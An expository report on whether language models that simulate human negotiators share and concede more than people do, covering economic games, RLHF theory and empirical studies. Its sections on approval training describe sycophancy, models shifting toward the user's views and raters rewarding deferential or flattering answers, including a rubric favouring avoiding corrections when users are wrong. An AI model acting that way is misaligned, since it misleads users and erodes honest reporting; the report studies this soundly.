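# Prosocial and agreeable bias in language models that simulate human bargainers

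## Simulated bargainers and the human behaviour they are compared with

A simulated bargainer is a language model that a researcher has prompted to act as a human party in a negotiation, such as a union official, the seller of a house or an anonymous student in an economics experiment. The researcher treats its offers, refusals and agreements as evidence about people, which works only if the model bargains roughly as people do. It may not, because companies train most of the models in public use to be helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant may share and concede more than a person with money at stake.

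Language models that simulate human bargainers may show prosocial bias, a tendency to share or cooperate more than people do in the same situation. They may also show agreeable bias, a tendency to accept, concede or express agreement more readily than people do. Measuring either bias requires knowing how people behave in that situation.

### Why researchers simulate bargaining

One reason to simulate bargainers is that experiments with people are slow to arrange, and the participants usually play for real money. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of ChatGPT with 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, whose choices in economic games a teaching platform had collected over several years. The chatbot data came from 30 short sessions for each role in each game. With a chatbot, a researcher can reword an offer and try again the same afternoon.

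Simulated bargainers can also be used for policy exercises. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) built a negotiation in which a financial regulator and four interested parties, including a large bank and a public-interest group, bargain for up to fifteen turns over limits on banks' trading. In a second scenario, the parties argue over who should lose electricity first in an emergency. A government could rehearse real talks this way to look for points where they would stall, provided that the simulated parties stall where real ones do. Andric does not claim that these scenarios are realistic.

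The most ambitious use of simulated bargainers concerns agreements that nobody has made. *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) proposes that people often choose what to do by working out what they would agree to if they could bargain openly, and then acting as if they had agreed to it. Suppose two people must choose the same option without talking. One option pays 10 to the first person and 1 to the second, and the other pays 5 to each. The first option has the larger total, but both people know the second person would not agree to it, so both choose the even split.

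The theory has two parts. A virtual bargain must be feasible, which means that neither player can exploit the other by departing from it: no change of move benefits one player at the other's expense. Among feasible bargains, the best one has the largest product of the players' gains, a measure that Misyak and Chater take from John Nash's theory of bargaining:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is what a player gets from the bargain and d is what that player gets without one. If players get nothing when they fail to match, the lopsided option above scores 10 × 1 = 10 and the even one scores 5 × 5 = 25.

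Misyak and Chater tested the idea with a game in which two players each earn 30 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 40. Mutual cooperation is not feasible, because each could exploit the other. The researchers then added a third move, a "boobytrap", which works like cooperation but reduces its user's payoff by 1 and leaves a defecting opponent with −100. If both players set the trap, they get 29 each and neither can gain by defecting. Standard game theory still predicts mutual defection, since anyone who expects the other to set a trap would earn 1 more by cooperating. The human participants' choices fitted the virtual bargain well but not the standard prediction.

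Misyak and Chater were writing about human minds, and they treat Nash's product as a provisional measure because no complete theory of real negotiation exists. A language model seems to offer a way round that gap, because researchers can simulate the conversation and see how it ends. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, applied virtual bargaining to moral psychology, and researchers could easily go on to cite simulated agreement as grounds for a norm. In such cases there is usually no real agreement to compare with the simulated one, so a bias toward agreement could go unnoticed.

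### Playing, predicting and negotiating for a client

Studies of language models and bargaining give the models three different tasks, and often mix them. In the first, the model plays a game as itself, as when Mei and colleagues gave ChatGPT the instructions that human players receive and asked what it would choose. In the second, the model predicts or imitates what a person would do, which is the task of a simulated bargainer in the strict sense. In the third, the model negotiates for a client and tries to get them a good deal.

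How a model plays and how it predicts people will play both bear on fidelity, which is how closely the distribution of simulated behaviour matches the distribution of human behaviour. The two can differ. A model might give away half of its money when asked to play, yet correctly predict that many students would keep everything. Generous play is therefore only indirect evidence about how the model simulates someone else. It matters most when the prompt gives little information about the person, because the model's own habits can then influence the simulation most.

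Benchmarks for negotiating on a client's behalf score a model on the value of its deals, whether the parties left gains unclaimed, and how often it beats its opponent. Andric calls a model that does this task well a "solver" and contrasts it with a "sampler", which reproduces the range of plausible human behaviour, including conceding late, misjudging one's own leverage, settling for poor terms, and sometimes failing to agree. A concession that would be a mistake for a solver may be right for a sampler. Many people are weak negotiators, so evidence that a model is one does not by itself show that it is more agreeable than people.

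*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers, draws a similar line between studies that ask what models themselves do and studies that use them as proxies for humans. The audit also found a problem with using famous games for either purpose. Its team showed six recent models the instructions from each study and asked them to infer what the study was about. For every study of bargaining over a division that the team could assess, a group that includes the dictator and ultimatum games, at least half of the models recognised the purpose. For just over half of the studies of open-ended negotiation, fewer than half of the models did. A model that recognises the ultimatum game may be repeating what it has read about the game, in which case its choices are a poor guide to how it would negotiate a lease.

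### Base models, post-trained models and the sale of a bicycle

Developers make a language model in two stages. They first train it on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, adjusting it to give as much probability as possible to what the human author wrote. This produces a base model, which is built to imitate human writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. This produces a post-trained model, which papers also call "aligned" or "instruction-tuned". It is an open question, according to Andric, how much of the imitation remains after the second stage, and one worry is that training on human approval teaches a model to concede.

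In a simple example of bargaining, Anna is selling a bicycle, and a shop has offered her $400 for it. Ben wants to buy it, but he can get an equally good one elsewhere for $500. These figures are their reservation values, the worst prices each would accept. Any price between $400 and $500 leaves both better off than no deal, so they are bargaining over how to split the $100 difference. At $430, Anna gains $30 and Ben gains $70.

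Anna and Ben may still fail to agree. Anna asks for $520, Ben counters with $380, each waits for the other to move, and Ben leaves. A negotiation that ends without agreement is an impasse, and this one costs them a combined $100. If the shop had offered Anna $550, an impasse would have been the correct result, because no price would have suited both.

A researcher can simulate the sale with a base model by writing the opening of a transcript and letting the model continue it, or with a post-trained model by giving it an instruction such as "You are Ben. You want the bicycle. Do not pay more than $500." An agreeable Ben accepts $490 at once, where a person would have haggled. A prosocial Anna opens at $450 because that splits the gain evenly. Suppose a hundred simulated sales all end at $450, while among a hundred human pairs a dozen walk away and the rest settle anywhere from $405 to $495.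 The average price could be identical, but the simulation would still be a bad one, because a researcher relying on it would conclude that such sales never fail and that neither side ever gets a poor deal.

### The standard games

Most of the evidence on prosocial bias comes from a few laboratory games. The rules of the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games below follow Mei and colleagues, with round sums of money for illustration.

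- In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $100 and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts $30, the proposer keeps $70; if the responder rejects, both get nothing.
- In the trust game, an investor with $100 passes any part of it to a "banker", and the experimenter triples what is passed. If the investor sends $50, the banker holds $150 and may return any amount. Returning $75 would leave the investor with $125.
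- In the public goods game, each of four players has $20 and decides how much to put into a common pot, and every player then receives half of the pot's total. If all four contribute everything, each ends with $40. A player who contributes nothing while the others give everything ends with $50, because each dollar contributed brings its giver back only 50 cents.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect. In the version that Misyak and Chater use, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The repeated game runs for several rounds (five in Mei and colleagues' version), so players can reward or punish what the other did before.
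- In alternating-offers bargaining, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks with every refusal. If $100 would fall to $50 after one refusal, and the second proposal is final, the second proposer could hope to claim nearly all of that $50. A selfish first proposer therefore does best to offer about $50 at the outset.

### What people do

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003), a standard reference on the ultimatum game, is a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Purely selfish players would offer the smallest possible amount and reject no offers.

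Individual studies can differ widely from the overall averages. Twenty-one participants in Peru, dividing $160, offered 26% on average, while eleven in Japan, dividing $50, offered 51%. Rejection rates vary more from study to study than offers do. Most of the original papers did not report how offers varied within a study, so Oosterbeek and colleagues treat each experiment as a single data point, and they call averages a crude summary.

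The 16% refusal rate must also be used carefully as a yardstick for agreeable bias, because it depends on what proposers offer as well as on how readily responders reject low offers. Larger shares are refused less often, so if simulated proposers always offered half, simulated responders would hardly ever refuse, even if they were as sensitive to low offers as people are. A fair test has to compare responses to the same offer. The meta-analysis also left out experiments with hypothetical stakes, whereas Mei and colleagues could not pay a chatbot and asked it what it would do, so a gap between model and human may partly reflect the lack of real money.

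People give less in the dictator game, where they need not fear rejection. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, found that people gave about 28% on average across the published experiments. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked the meta-study and found it robust, with the important exception that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. Small changes in procedure also affect behaviour in the trust game. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, pooled 84 runs and traced about 40% of the variance in trust to differences in experimental protocol. A human benchmark is therefore less useful the more its rules differ from those the model faced.

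The spread of choices matters as much as the mean in all of these games. In Mei and colleagues' human data, choices cluster around several separate values. A sizeable share of people give nothing as dictators, return nothing as bankers and contribute nothing to the common pot, while investors in the trust game lean toward extremes. In the prisoner's dilemma, about 45% cooperated in the first round. A model that always gave 28% as dictator would match the human average but resemble few actual people. Mei and colleagues point out that thirty runs of one chatbot are closer to one person answering thirty times than to thirty people. A narrow range is therefore a fault only when the model stands for a population rather than an individual.

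Human benchmarks for open-ended negotiation are much weaker. Andric cites experiments to support the claim that most human negotiations end in agreement, but gives no rate of impasse. A general rate would mean little anyway, because the experimenter sets the reservation values, which determine how hard agreement is to reach. In the PIMMUR audit, only 15% of negotiation studies checked their results against human data, compared with 56% of studies of bargaining over a division.

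For policy talks, Andric uses negotiated rulemaking, a US procedure in which an agency and the affected parties draft a regulation together before the agency proposes it. Andric puts full consensus at roughly a third of proceedings, crediting Langbein and Kerwin and Coglianese (1997), but the figure is shaky. Coglianese's census, in *Assessing Consensus*, found that of 67 negotiated rulemakings announced by the end of 1996, 35 had produced a final rule, 19 were pending and agencies had abandoned 13. Neither a final rule nor abandonment shows whether all the parties agreed. Coglianese also describes an earlier sample by Kerwin and Langbein in which seven of eight negotiations at the Environmental Protection Agency succeeded, but notes that it is unclear how they chose the eight and that they dropped one controversial case. Agencies are also supposed to use the procedure only where consensus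 is reasonably likely, so even an accurate rate would describe unusually promising disputes.

Loose benchmarks can still rule out extreme results. Andric's test is based on the observation that no documented kind of multi-party bargaining always ends the same way. If all fifteen simulated negotiations end alike, the underlying rate of that ending is at least 80%, at 95% confidence, and the model fails whether the ending was deadlock or compromise. The test deliberately lets milder departures pass. It would not detect the bias of a model that reached agreement in 75% of cases where people managed 60%. Detecting a bias of that size requires a comparison with people who faced the same bargaining problem under the same rules.

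## How training on human approval could make a model concede

The training that turns a base model into an assistant favours answers people approve of, and people may approve of a polite acceptance even when they would have held out for more money themselves.

### From base model to assistant

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes in three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects good answers to instructions and trains the base model to imitate those instead of everything people write.

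Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The scores have to predict the raters' choices according to this rule:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time.

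Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Too much adjustment lets the language model exploit flaws in the reward model, so the developer also subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point.

Suppose Anna demands $490 for her bicycle, and a rater compares two possible replies from Ben. In one, he thanks her and accepts. In the other, he calls the price silly and threatens to buy elsewhere. The rater has to pick the better reply and isn't asked which one a real buyer would write. If raters tend to prefer the polite acceptance, accepting earns a higher score, and the final training step makes the model accept more often.

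### How reward tilts the odds of accepting

If the final step reaches the best result it could in theory reach, that result has an exact form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In this formula, y is a possible response, π₀(y) is the model's probability of giving that response before the final step, and π*(y) is the probability afterwards. The reward for the response is r(y), and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty, which lets the model shift further toward responses that the reward model scores highly.

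Suppose a model accepts Anna's $490 with probability 0.60 and refuses with probability 0.40, acceptance earns 1 more unit of reward than refusal, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of accepting by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and leaves the weight of refusing unchanged. The weights become 4.43 and 0.40, so the new probability of accepting is 4.43/4.83, or about 0.92. Refusals fall from 40% to 8%, even though no one told the model that buyers are easily satisfied.

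Training on human approval shifts a model's behaviour most where the model was undecided. Itai Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability of the behaviour. With the same reward, a model that already accepts 98% of the time rises only to 99.7%. Real bargaining includes many offers that a sensible person could either accept or reject, and for those offers the same reward can greatly change how often a simulation accepts.

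The formula usually reduces variety as well. A proposer in the ultimatum game might offer $10, $30 or $50 out of $100, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. If those offers earn rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and β is again 0.5, the probabilities become 4.7%, 25.6% and 69.7%. The average offer rises from $34 to $43, and the standard deviation falls from about $15 to $11. The $10 offers become rare, although they matter a good deal to anyone studying how often talks fail.

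The same training can also make a model's choices more varied. A model that accepted only 10% of the time would accept 45% of the time afterwards. Variety shrinks when the reward favours what the model already tends to do, or is strong enough to turn a rare response into the dominant one.

### Preference collapse

Even if a reward model recorded human preferences perfectly, a model trained on it would not reproduce their proportions. Xiao and colleagues note that if 51% of raters prefer one answer, a model that only maximises reward will give that answer every time. The penalty for departing from the starting model does not solve this, because it carries over that model's biases. Suppose 70% of raters prefer accepting an offer and the starting model already accepts 90% of the time. With β at 1, the trained model accepts about 95% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse"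 for the extreme case, in which the minority response practically disappears.

They looked for the conditions for collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Given two answers to the same prompt, the starting model often put nearly all the probability on one of them, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly split. Length may be part of the reason, since a longer answer is nearly always less probable than a shorter one. A different penalty, which rewards the model for keeping its answers varied, cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The experiment supports the mechanism, but its prompts came from ordinary chat, so it does not measure how large the effect would be in a negotiation.

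*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead traces the loss of variety to the goal of maximising expected reward, and treats the penalty as only partly limiting that loss. Both accounts are consistent with the same formula, because the reward dominates when β is small, while a large β keeps the model close to its starting point, including any imbalance it had there.

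"Collapse" is also a slight exaggeration. A proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) implies that every response with some probability before training keeps some afterward, so a simulated Ben can still walk away. But if he does so in one sale out of 200, a researcher who runs 100 sales will probably never see it.

### Why raters might reward concession

So far this report has assumed that conceding is rewarded. One reason to expect this is that a rater is not a party to the deal. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the equal split in the dictator game as a social norm. On this view, a player who gives less than half feels psychological discomfort, which grows with the distance from an even split, and weighs it against the money. A rater can favour the norm without giving up any money.

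In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Eilam Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) call the result a normative bias, meaning that the model learns the behaviour people endorse instead of how they actually behave. Raters approve of fair and cooperative replies, but people with something at stake also bluff and retaliate.

Itai Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may also prefer a deferential answer because it feels supportive or saves the user's face, even if the rater does not share the user's opinion. A rater who does share it may choose the answer simply because they agree with it. The researchers conjecture that this second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports evidence that participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less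 biased, so raters may not notice that they are rewarding flattery.

A habit of agreeing with the user could carry over to bargaining, because researchers often give the model the other party's offers as user messages. But a rater might dislike a model contradicting someone about a fact without minding it refusing their price.

### What preference data reward

Most of the direct evidence concerns sycophancy, which means shifting one's stated view toward the listener's without a reason. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analysed the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also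 raised an answer's chances of being chosen.

Itai Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Approval training can therefore reduce deference as well as increase it, depending on the prompt.

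Their analysis also shows that the answer raters prefer in most comparisons does not determine which way training pushes the model. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons, and the correction by 95 to 5 in a tenth. The one strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones, so agreement gets the lower average reward. Similarly, raters might mildly prefer concessions but strongly dislike Ben paying more than his limit.

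The newest audit suggests that human preferences are an even weaker source of agreeableness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets and distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The most common result in all three datasets was a tie.

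The preference for agreement was also often largest where agreement was appropriate, as when the user had a fact right. Where agreement was inappropriate, the datasets differed. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. This is evidence against the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to provide it, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the comparisons they audited.

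A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. In the HH-RLHF data overall, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons, excluding ties, which implies a reward advantage of 0.35. If accepting an offer had the same advantage, an acceptance rate of 60% would rise to 68% with β at 1, 75% with β at 0.5, and 98% with β at 0.1. Xiao and colleagues used all three values in their experiments. The small gaps therefore do not rule out a large agreeable bias, but the reward for accepting an offer could be quite different from the reward for agreeing in chat.

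Some developers replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric, which can introduce a preference for deference that no rater expressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics for 20 values. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the rubrics promoted the values, 37.9% under a neutral judge, and 36.9% when the rubrics promoted the opposite. The difference is modest, even though the team had picked the values most likely to produce one. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

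### Rival explanations

Other causes could produce the same yielding behaviour, and several would remain if developers stopped using human approval altogether.

A model's tendency to concede may come from pretraining. Much of what people write praises fairness and compromise, and a base model that imitates this writing may be generous before anyone has rated its answers. If so, assistant training should change the tendency little. Comparing the same model before and after that training would test this.

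Models often recognise famous games, so memory of those games could also explain why they concede. Textbooks contain both the selfish solution and the offers that real proposers make, and a model could repeat either. If memory is responsible, the model's choices should change when a researcher keeps the payoffs but presents the ultimatum game as a dispute over a lease. A bias that came from a general tendency to concede should remain after this change.

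A model may concede because its prompt encourages helpfulness. Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, and even the chat format may lead it to act like one. This explanation predicts that the same model will bargain harder once the researcher removes those cues, which can be tested by varying the wording while keeping the model fixed.

A model may also concede because it makes arithmetic errors. A simulated Anna who miscalculates a discount might accept $380 for a bicycle that a shop would buy for $400. Poor arithmetic should produce mistakes in both directions, including absurd demands and refusals of good offers, and the mistakes should shrink when the prompt states what each option pays. An agreeable bias, by contrast, should mostly benefit the other side and persist when the model can state its own payoff correctly.

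Training in reasoning may push the other way, because developers often reward correct answers rather than pleasant ones, and the correct answer to a textbook bargaining problem is usually the selfish one. The tilting formula still applies, with a different r. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on economics problems, first with worked examples and then with rewards. Its accuracy rose from 48.3% to 63.0%, and when copies of the model played each other in games that were new to it, they reached the equilibrium of standard game theory more often. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) examines whether reasoning makes models more selfish, using three giving games and three costly punishment games. If reasoning training does have this effect, a recent post-trained model could show little prosocial bias overall because the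 two opposite pressures cancel. Comparing versions of one model with and without reasoning training would separate the two effects.

### Matched pairs and intermediate checkpoints

The most useful comparison is between a base model and the post-trained model built from it. The two share their size, design and pretraining text, so any difference between them must come from the later training or from how the researcher prompts them. Earlier evidence lacked this control. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) found that larger instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 chose more cooperative-looking actions, while other models hardly changed with size. That fits the explanation that training on human approval makes models concede, but a trend across sizes and model families cannot isolate what the training added.

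In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) carefully compared the prose style of base and post-trained models. They gave both the same human-written openings, matched the length of the continuations, and compared each with what the human author had written. The post-trained text was further from human text than the base text was in all five kinds of writing they tried. A bargaining study also needs to compare base models, post-trained models and humans.

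Prompt format is the main threat to a comparison of base and post-trained models, because post-trained models are built to respond in a chat and base models to continue a document. Eilam Shapira and colleagues therefore tested their 120 pairs twice, once with plain text for both models and once with the chat format for both. In multi-round games, the base model was still the better predictor of human choices about five times as often as the post-trained model.

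A matched pair also cannot show which training step was responsible. The tilting formula describes only the final step, and its starting point π₀ is the fine-tuned model, not the base model. A bias that appears during fine-tuning comes from the example answers, not the raters' comparisons. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates the steps by testing three checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from each of seven model lines: the base model, the fine-tuned model, and a later version optimised for preferences or other rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in games such as the public goods game.

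The results go against a simple account in which training on approval makes models more cooperative. When the models could see the last forty rounds, the fine-tuned and reward-optimised models both cooperated less on average than the base model. Lengthening the visible history also reduced cooperation more in these models than in the base model, and most of that extra decline had appeared by the fine-tuning stage, before any optimisation for reward. In one-shot public goods decisions, however, the reward-optimised models contributed about 9 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones, a difference that disappeared in repeated play. Approval training might therefore make a model more generous in a single choice without making it more cooperative over repeated rounds.

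The base models' high cooperation is not clear evidence of generosity either. In the public goods game, they contributed 60% of the time when each unit returned 0.8 to its giver and 57% when it returned only 0.4. The fine-tuned models' rate fell from 43% to 34% with the same change. The lower return triples the net cost of contributing a unit, from 0.2 to 0.6, so base models that contribute almost as often may be following a cooperative norm or may hardly be responding to the payoffs. Liu and colleagues did not run the same games with people, so their results show how training changes cooperation but not which checkpoint is closest to human behaviour.

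## Generosity and cooperation in simple sharing games

The first large comparison of chatbots and people in sharing games found that the chatbots were more generous. Later studies have mostly found the same in the dictator game, but results for cooperation vary widely with the model and the rules.

### How the early ChatGPT models played

Mei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in early 2023. Both models gave more than the students did on average:

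| | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game, out of $100 | $26 | $35 | $50 |
| Banker's return in the trust game, out of $150 | $59 | $113 | $89 |
| Contribution to the common pot, out of $20 | $9.0 | $11.2 | $10.3 |
| Cooperation in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma | 45% | 77% | 92% |

The returns and contributions in the table follow from the average payoffs that Mei and colleagues report. GPT-4 cooperated twice as often as the students in the prisoner's dilemma but put only about a dollar more into the pot. Both models always gave, returned and contributed something, unlike many students.

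GPT-4 cooperated conditionally. When the other player defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had begun by cooperating switched to defection in the second. In later rounds, however, the chatbots often went back to cooperating while the other player kept defecting.

A personality questionnaire would not have predicted the models' behavior in these games. GPT-4 scored higher than only 32% of human respondents on agreeableness, and GPT-3.5 higher than only 17%.

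Mei and colleagues also estimated what the chatbots appeared to be maximising. They assumed that a player values an outcome at

b × (own payoff) + (1 − b) × (partner's payoff)

where b = 1 describes a purely selfish player and b = 0 a purely selfless one. For each value of b, they calculated the best score available against human partners and how far the player's actual choices fell short of it. The value with the smallest average squared shortfall was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. The chatbots therefore acted as if they were maximising the average of the two players' payoffs. An older model showed a similar tendency. According to *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), a version of GPT-3 that received no instructions about fairness or self-interest consistently chose the outcome with the largest total payoff.

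The estimate is weaker evidence of generosity than it may seem. At b = 0.5, every division of $100 in the dictator game has the same value, so keeping everything fits as well as GPT-4's even split. Mei and colleagues therefore tried a second formula, which uses the square roots of the payoffs:

(b × √own + (1 − b) × √partner)²

At b = 0.5, an even split of $100 now scores 50 and keeping everything scores 25. The chatbots and the students differed more clearly under this formula, and the best weight for the students shifted toward selfishness.

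### Other chatbots and other prompts

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, ran the same games with the July 2024 versions of leading models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Most models gave $50 in the dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the five always cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 94% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 60%, all above the students' 45%. In the public goods game, most models tended to contribute $10, close to the students' average. The prosocial bias was therefore clear in the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma, but slight in the public goods game.

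The chatbots' choices also varied much less than people's. To compare whole distributions, Xie and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which choices would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The five models were between 20 and 24 units from the students, while the Meta and Mistral models were only 4.5 units from each other. A GPT-3.5 model from June 2023 was closer to the students than every other version tested, including newer ones, probably because its choices were relatively diverse.

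A chatbot can score well on the "Turing test" in Mei and colleagues' paper despite this lack of variety, because the test rewards a player that always makes a popular choice. The test draws one choice from a chatbot and one from a person, then compares how common each is among people. GPT-4's choice was more common in 45% of draws and less common in 31%.

The half-and-half split might simply come from prompts that tell the model to be helpful. Mei and colleagues used the standard system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". A system prompt gives a chatbot standing instructions before the user's message. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, varied this prompt for eight models in the dictator game. They wrote the task in ten neutral wordings and ran each one ten times.

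Most models tended to split the money evenly under every system prompt, including an empty one. Removing the word "helpful" is therefore not enough to remove the bias, though the chat format may still encourage assistant-like behaviour. Short system prompts made little difference, except to Mistral's Mixtral. Longer prompts, copied from real products, had a larger effect. DeepSeek's prompt for its own chatbot made several models, including some from Google and OpenAI, markedly more generous, and the prompt for xAI's Grok had a similar effect. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude changed little.

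The models also differed in consistency. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split, while Gemini's choices changed with small differences in wording. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums. The models were generally generous, but Alibaba's Qwen kept more for itself more often than the others did. The Qwen model had only 7 billion parameters, so its behaviour may reflect its size as much as its training.

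### Even splits and the fear of rejection

People offer about 40% of the money in the ultimatum game but give only about 28% in the dictator game, partly because the recipient in the dictator game can't reject the split. Comparing a model's choices in the two games can therefore help distinguish a habit of sharing from a strategy for avoiding rejection.

Consider a proposer who cares only about money. Suppose responders accept $50 out of $100 with probability 0.95, $40 with probability 0.85 and $20 with probability 0.45. Offering an amount x earns, on average,

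(100 − x) × (probability that the responder accepts x)

which comes to $47.50, $51 and $36 for the three offers. The selfish proposer should offer $40, but would give nothing in the dictator game. A large offer in the ultimatum game is thus weak evidence of generosity.

In Mei and colleagues' data, GPT-4 always offered $50 in the ultimatum game. Judging by the students' responses, this would have earned it $46 on average, while the students earned $34 as proposers. An even split was more profitable than typical human play, which helps explain why the best estimate of b was 1 (purely selfish) in the ultimatum game and about 0.5 in the others.

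GPT-4 also gave exactly $50 in the dictator game, where no one could reject its choice, so the risk of rejection cannot explain the gift. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 shares equally by default, which probably also explains its ultimatum offers. GPT-3.5 typically offered more in the ultimatum game than it gave in the dictator game, so the older model behaved more like people in this respect.

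A model that offers the same amount in both games may still be responding to the threat of rejection. Students would have accepted GPT-4's $50 about 92% of the time, so a player who already gives half has little reason to offer more. A better test would vary which offers the prompt says the responder will refuse. If the responder refuses anything below $60, a strategic proposer should raise its offer to $60. If the responder accepts anything, a selfish proposer should offer almost nothing, while a model with a sharing default should still offer half.

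A model that offers more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game is not necessarily strategic. In many of Xie and colleagues' sessions, Gemini 1.5 Pro split the money evenly as dictator but offered $90 to $99 as proposer. People also offer more as proposer, but no sensible fear of rejection would lead someone to give away nearly everything. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* compared advice from an older version of GPT-3.5 in dictator and ultimatum games with €10 at stake, and found that the advice considered reciprocity but not strategic risk.

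As the responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as $1, which fewer than a fifth of students would do. This could reflect agreeable bias, but a purely selfish responder would also accept $1, so the game cannot distinguish the two. GPT-4's answer was also fragile, because it demanded more on average when the prompt mentioned the proposer's gender, whichever gender that was.

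### Predicting what people will give

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) tested whether a model that plays generously can still predict how selfishly other people will act. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, they collected the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries, gave each set to GPT-4, and asked how 1,000 people in that country would choose.

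One experiment gave each participant an envelope of ten $1 bills and let them take as many as they liked. GPT-4 estimated that out of 1,000 people, 200 would take everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would leave half, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave it all. If each group is spread evenly over the whole-dollar amounts it covers, the average gift is $3.75.

Across the 94 standard dictator games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% on average, while they actually gave 30.6%. Its prediction was too high in 74 of the 94. For 41 experiments, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the full distributions:

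| Choice | Predicted by GPT-4 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Gave nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Gave half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Gave everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that choices would cluster at these three points, so its predictions captured human variety much better than its own choices, which were always to give half. But it greatly overestimated how many people would give everything away. It also underestimated how many would split evenly, so its predictions did not simply mirror its own behavior.

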